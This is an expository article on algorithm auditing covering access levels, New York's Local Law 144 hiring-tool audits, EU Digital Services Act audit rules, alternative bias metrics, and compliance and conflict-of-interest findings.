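Koshiyama and colleagues write that the law requires Level 4 access, but in their own table, comparing selection rates needs only Level 3. The auditor needs even less than that, just a spreadsheet with each applicant's group and the tool's decision. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, analysed the city's metrics without assuming access to the inputs, the model or the true outcomes. No level in the survey matches an auditor with only this spreadsheet, who cannot run the model but has real results that a Level 2 auditor lacks.

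Koshiyama and Airlie Hilliard co-wrote both the survey and the 2023 paper, so the mistake probably comes from wording. In "outcome access", "outcome" means the correct answer y, but in discussions of the law it usually means the tool's decision. The difference matters to anyone reading a published audit because at Level 4 the auditor could have checked whether the tool was accurate and whether it made more mistakes about one group, but Local Law 144 requires neither check.

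### What the Digital Services Act requires

But the survey understates the access that European law requires. Koshiyama and colleagues say the Digital Services Act requires only Level 1, at which the auditor has no direct access to the algorithm. Article 37 of the act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These companies must give the auditors "access to all relevant data and premises" and answer their questions.

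The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules and extends the auditors' access to personal data, computer systems, testing environments and staff. Every audit must analyse the platform's compliance, including its algorithmic systems where relevant. Auditors must also run tests if they reasonably doubt the platform's compliance or what it has told them, or if they otherwise judge tests necessary. The Commission suggests, for instance, that they reproduce the platform's accuracy figures or try adversarial attacks on the live system. The rules in effect give auditors whatever access the audit needs, which could reach Level 7.

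The survey's reading has some merit, because much of the audit concerns a process. Auditors ask whether the platform looked diligently for risks such as illegal content, and whether its countermeasures are effective. In their OECD essay, Koshiyama and colleagues call it "more of a process audit", which fairly describes its subject but doesn't imply that the auditor may see only the process.

The first audits used less of this access than the law allows. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the public audit reports from late 2024 on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found little technical depth. The act forbids platforms from targeting advertising at users by profiling them when the platforms are reasonably certain that the users are minors. Meta's auditors based this certainty on users' stated ages. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations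 before and after changing a user's settings, which requires at least Level 2, but did not quantify the difference. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked evidence about changes to its recommender system. Solarova and colleagues noticed that such admissions accompanied negative conclusions, while unsupported claims elsewhere accompanied positive ones. They could not see the confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests.

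The act also weakens the survey's case for keeping Level 7 internal. It gives outside auditors deep access, binds them to professional secrecy, and provides for a version of the report without confidential information. Auditors can therefore see secrets without competitors or the public learning them, so detailed access and secrecy conflict less than the survey's scale implies.

Its independence rules are also stricter than any in the survey. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and for 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited. Auditors still recommend remedies when they find a fault, but they must wait 12 months before selling the platform help with the repair.

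### How the city's metric for scores can mislead

Many hiring tools give applicants a score, such as 0 to 100, instead of a yes or no. An impact ratio needs a selection rate, so the city had to decide how to handle scores. Its first draft used no selection rate and divided one group's mean score by that of the highest-scoring group. The revised rules count everyone at or above the median score of the whole sample as selected. Filippi and colleagues argue that both versions can miss bias, because two groups may have the same mean and median but very different score distributions.

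One of their invented examples has two groups whose scores follow bell curves centred on 50, one narrower than the other. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 for group A and 15 for group B. Both of the city's metrics equal 1, which suggests perfect fairness, but the result depends heavily on where the employer sets the cut-off:

| Cut-off score | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for the worse-off group |
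|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 0.76 (group B) |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 (group A) |

An employer who wanted only the best scorers would choose almost nobody from group A, and the audit would not show this. In a second example, one group scores around 50 while the other group's scores are either very low or very high. In a third, the groups' scores differ only in their upper halves. The city's metrics show little or no bias in either of these examples.

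Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, from rejecting nobody to rejecting everybody. If p is the share of applicants rejected, they summarise the results in two ways:

AucDI = average of the impact ratio over all p

PfDI = share of all p at which the impact ratio is at least 0.8

The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a lower ratio is a sign of unfair selection. The authors also use 0.8 as the pass mark for each of the new metrics, though they acknowledge that other thresholds are possible. Both metrics can give more weight to likely cut-offs, but in the paper the authors weight every cut-off equally. This suits few employers, because one who hires the top 5% has no use for the ratio at a cut-off that rejects only 10%.

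They then tested real data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100. The data covered 77,460 candidates whose sex and ethnicity were known. The company used a cut-off of 50, so the authors could compare the city's median metric with the impact ratio at the real cut-off. Ten models and two characteristics gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, all concerning ethnicity, the two measures fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group:

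| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

The median metric missed a low ratio in three of the four cases. The most serious was Model 5, where every ethnic group passed at the median, but the ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was below 0.8 at the real cut-off. The metric would still have flagged Model 3, because its median ratio for Black candidates was 0.72. For Model 1, the two ratios are almost the same but fall on either side of 0.8.

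The same data support Filippi and colleagues' criticism of the median better than they support either proposed replacement. For Model 5, every group also passed under AucDI. PfDI detected the problem, but it flagged Asian and white candidates under Model 2, where every group passed at the real cut-off. The researchers note that PfDI flags bias more often than the other metrics, and they recommend calculating several. They also recommend significance tests but report none for these figures, so chance may explain some of the narrow results.

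When an employer's cut-off is known, Filippi and colleagues prefer to calculate the ordinary impact ratio at that cut-off. To do this, the auditor has to learn how the employer uses the scores. The survey's seven levels don't include that information, because they cover only the model, its data and how the developers built it.

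## How the papers were cited, used and criticised

The citation count for the survey by Koshiyama and colleagues depends on which of its three versions an index counts. In June 2024 the index ScienceOpen listed 13 works citing the preprint, and another index, Dimensions, listed 28 citing the journal article, which had been out for only a few weeks. By March 2026 the document site UPDF AI listed 80 citations for the preprint but did not name its source.

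Adding these numbers together would probably count some citing works more than once. Of the three most recent citing works in Dimensions, two came out in August 2023 and March 2024, before the journal article, so they presumably cited an earlier version. The other 25 were older, so nearly all of the 28 must be citations of earlier versions, and some of ScienceOpen's 13 are probably among them. The bibliography DBLP lists the magazine version, *Algorithm Auditing*, as a separate work, so a paper that cites both it and the preprint adds to two totals. The rise from 13 to 80 does not measure growth either, because the two figures may come from indexes that cover different journals.

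### What later researchers took from the papers

A citation may only acknowledge a paper. An auditor would be using the work if they organised an audit around the founders' list of risks, or reported which of the seven levels of access applied.

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, cite the survey without doing either. They credit Koshiyama and colleagues with naming a new industry, "Auditing and Assurance of Algorithms", and list the survey among works that find auditing frameworks inconsistent. When they discuss access, they sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the company: internal, cooperative or external. This relationship doesn't determine how much the auditor can see, since an employee may have very little access and an outsider a great deal.

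Rhea and colleagues' own audit is still a useful test of the survey's ideas. It covered Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict job applicants' personalities from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Ninety-four graduate students at New York University took part, and most supplied both a résumé and a profile. The researchers varied details that should not affect the results, such as the file format, and compared the scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 between versions and preferred 0.95, following standards from psychological testing.

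Both products gave substantially different profiles for the same person depending on whether the source was a résumé or LinkedIn. Crystal often changed its scores when a résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF. Humantic AI permanently associated an email address with a LinkedIn link once it had processed a document containing both. The researchers could then submit a page containing only the email address and get the same personality score back.

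The students all came from technical programmes, so the exact correlations might differ among other applicants, but a score that depends on the file format is a poor measure of anyone's personality.

In the survey's terms, this was roughly a Level 2 audit. Rhea and colleagues could run the products on documents they supplied, but they did not see the models or any employer's applicants. That was enough to conclude that the products were not valid tests. They also avoided the problem of missing outcomes, which makes hiring audits so difficult, by comparing two predictions about the same person. The survey's formula for adversarial risk instead compares each prediction with a correct answer y.

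The founders' group had a more direct influence through its 2023 paper on New York's scoring metric (Filippi and colleagues). In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the Local Law 144 audits they could find and cited the 2023 paper on the weakness of the median. They recommended measuring disparities "at all points in the distribution of applicant scores", essentially as Filippi and colleagues had proposed.

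Gerchick and colleagues, however, cite other researchers on access. One arrangement they favour is "de facto white-box access", in which a company lets auditors run any test they like through an interface without handing over the model's parameters. No level on the survey's scale fits this arrangement, because on that scale more detailed findings require the company to reveal more of its secrets. Gerchick and colleagues also report that the New York audits typically did not state the auditor's level of access. Holistic AI produced a fifth of the reports in the sample, so the survey's seven levels don't seem to have become a reporting convention even in the market where the founders' own company works.

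Governments also took up algorithm auditing, but this is weak evidence that the papers influenced them. In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, published *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper on the existing audit landscape and the regulators' possible role in it. The forum said the paper was meant to start debate and should not be taken as policy.

### Whether a tool's premises are sound

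In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (2022), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Rumman Chowdhury argue that an audit of a hiring tool must examine whether the ideas behind the tool are sound. For example, Rhea and colleagues explain that an employer who uses a personality test assumes that the traits are real, that the test measures them, and that they predict job performance. Psychologists have long doubted the last assumption. A 1965 review of the research found little evidence that personality tests predicted performance, as did several later reviews. The company behind DiSC, the personality scheme that both Humantic AI and Crystal use, advises against using the scores to screen applicants.

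An auditor could test such a tool for bias, robustness, privacy and explainability without raising this issue. A tool that assigned scores at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, leak no personal data and be easy to explain.

Koshiyama and colleagues could reply that random scores would fail on efficacy, the fifth risk in their OECD essay. An auditor who checked whether high scorers became good employees would be testing the most important premise of a personality test. Their framework also includes an impact assessment, where someone could object to the whole idea of such a test.

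This reply answers some premises better than others. Checking a tool's predictions requires data on actual job performance, which doesn't exist for rejected applicants. A tool might also predict performance for a bad reason, for instance because managers give better reviews to people who resemble themselves, and its efficacy would still look excellent.

Sloane also co-wrote the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal. Rhea and colleagues test what the vendors must be assuming, such as that a résumé and a LinkedIn profile are interchangeable, without accepting or rejecting the theory of personality testing. Inconsistent results would show that a tool is unsound, but the method cannot show that a tool is sound, because a test can be consistently wrong.

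### Compliance with Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software, so its experience is a good test of the founders' prediction that audits would become compulsory.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these figures. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, has concluded that the law does not apply, or does not use such software.

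Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, although not all such software makes or recommends decisions. Although audits are required yearly, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They may have missed some, because the city keeps no central list and employers post their audits in different places, sometimes overwriting the old one.

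The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. According to the website AI Audits USA, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies.

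According to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx reposted in *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), the department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants to these employers often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain, and a system that relies on complaints will miss the employers who ignore the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has committed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit.

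The prediction was right about legislation but, at least in New York, too optimistic about practice. When Koshiyama and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that audits were becoming the norm, few of the city's employers had published one. They also forecast exponential growth over the following decade, which it's too early to judge.

### Assurance without a settled standard

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that even companies that comply may engage in "audit-washing", which means using an audit to make a system look trustworthy when the audit does not justify that. It calls on the audit industry to agree on what audits are for and how to conduct them.

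Koshiyama and colleagues warn that assurance covers only the framework against which the auditor tested the system, so they can reply that they never promised more. That is a good reply to someone who reads the caveats. But an applicant or a buyer is more likely to see a headline, and several headlines in the New York audits are misleading.

Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Warden AI, an audit company, published a dashboard with green, yellow and red ratings. Every result was green, although the audit used only test data rather than real hiring records. The survey recommends a similar traffic-light display. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data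 for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

The law permits test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data, some of which had no evident connection to the tool being audited. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios could not be used to measure bias in the actual tool.

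Even an audit that uses real hiring data may include little or none from the employer that publishes it, because the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about HireVue's tools. Pooling could explain the repetition, but readers could not tell whether it did. If the employers set different cut-off scores, the same audit could be accurate for one of them and badly misleading for another.

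Missing data cause the most trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out of the calculations. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If s is the number of people known to belong to the group whom the tool selected, n the number known to belong to it who applied, and m the number of applicants with missing information, then:

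s ÷ (n + m) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + m) ÷ (n + m)

If all the missing applicants belong to the group, its selection rate is at the lower limit when the tool rejected them all and at the upper limit when it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the most favoured group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, and another 50 applicants did not state their ethnicity. The published ratio for group B would be 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. If all 50 of those applicants belonged to group B, the true ratio could be anywhere from (45 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, if none were selected, to (95 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.50 = 1.27, if all were.

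By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. That is close to a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed that the applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range fairly easily. They may not know the missing applicants' ethnicity, but they can usually find out how many of them the tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting this number. If the tool in the example selected 20 of the 50, group B's ratio would be lowest when all 30 rejected applicants belonged to it and none of the 20 selected ones did, and highest in the reverse case. The range would shrink to between 0.69 and 1.08, again with group A's rate held constant.

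*Null Compliance* covers 386 published ratios, of which 96% exceeded 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible because each audit can report many ratios. If every audit reported 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being low, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger sample involved race, alone or combined with sex, where groups are often small and chance has more influence.

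Some auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. Each ratio compares a group with the most favoured group, so none should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A certificate covering robustness or explainability would leave far more room for interpretation than an impact ratio does, because the survey sets no general pass marks for either.

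### Authors who sell audits

Koshiyama is the survey's lead author and, according to Holistic AI, the company's co-chief executive. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports in the sample that Gerchick and colleagues studied, more than any other auditor. The founders therefore took a leading share of one part of a market that they had predicted and argued society needed. Holistic AI also says that Koshiyama has helped to advance the use of AI at businesses including Unilever, where one of the survey's authors worked.

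The authors disclosed their affiliations, so readers can allow for them. Readers can also check most of the survey's content, such as the formula for the average odds difference. The conflict of interest matters more for judgements they can't check this way, such as the claim that auditing is the natural next phase of AI ethics, or the choice to leave the definition of fairness to the client.

The paper by Filippi and colleagues is some evidence of independence. Two of the survey's authors helped to write it, and it shows that the city's metric can miss bias, which reflected poorly on the audits that Holistic AI was selling. The finding may also have suited the company, because more elaborate metrics could mean more work for specialist auditors.

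A better test would be whether the company's audits are more or less strict than its competitors'. Gerchick and colleagues published a dataset that records the auditor for each result, so a researcher could check whether some auditors more often accept test data or leave out missing applicants. Differences in the ratios would be harder to interpret, because auditors have different clients, whose tools may differ in quality.

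### Audits of AI developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

SB 1047 fits the founders' prediction that demand for audits would spread, but its audits differ from those in the survey. Koshiyama and colleagues mostly describe the audit of a single-task algorithm, such as one that ranks applicants, where an auditor can compare the output with a correct answer. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked whether the developer followed the bill's safety rules, which is closer to the survey's review of governance than to its formulas.

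### The group's work on language models

The founders' group has also extended its work from tools that score or classify people to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The bibliography *Adriano S. Koshiyama* lists a 2024 preprint on auditing these models for stereotypes in the text they produce. In the same year the group released JobFair, a benchmark for gender bias in how language models assess résumés, and SAGED, a set of tools for building bias tests.

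The survey's formulas are harder to apply to language models because a written answer rarely has a single correct version to use as y. An auditor counting stereotypes also needs a way to recognise them. If a second model does this, its errors and biases affect the result, so the auditor would have to check that model too.

In hiring, an auditor can avoid this difficulty by giving a language model the same résumé twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and comparing the two scores. Like the comparison of PDF and plain-text résumés, this test requires no record of which applicants were suitable, and anyone who can query the model can run it.
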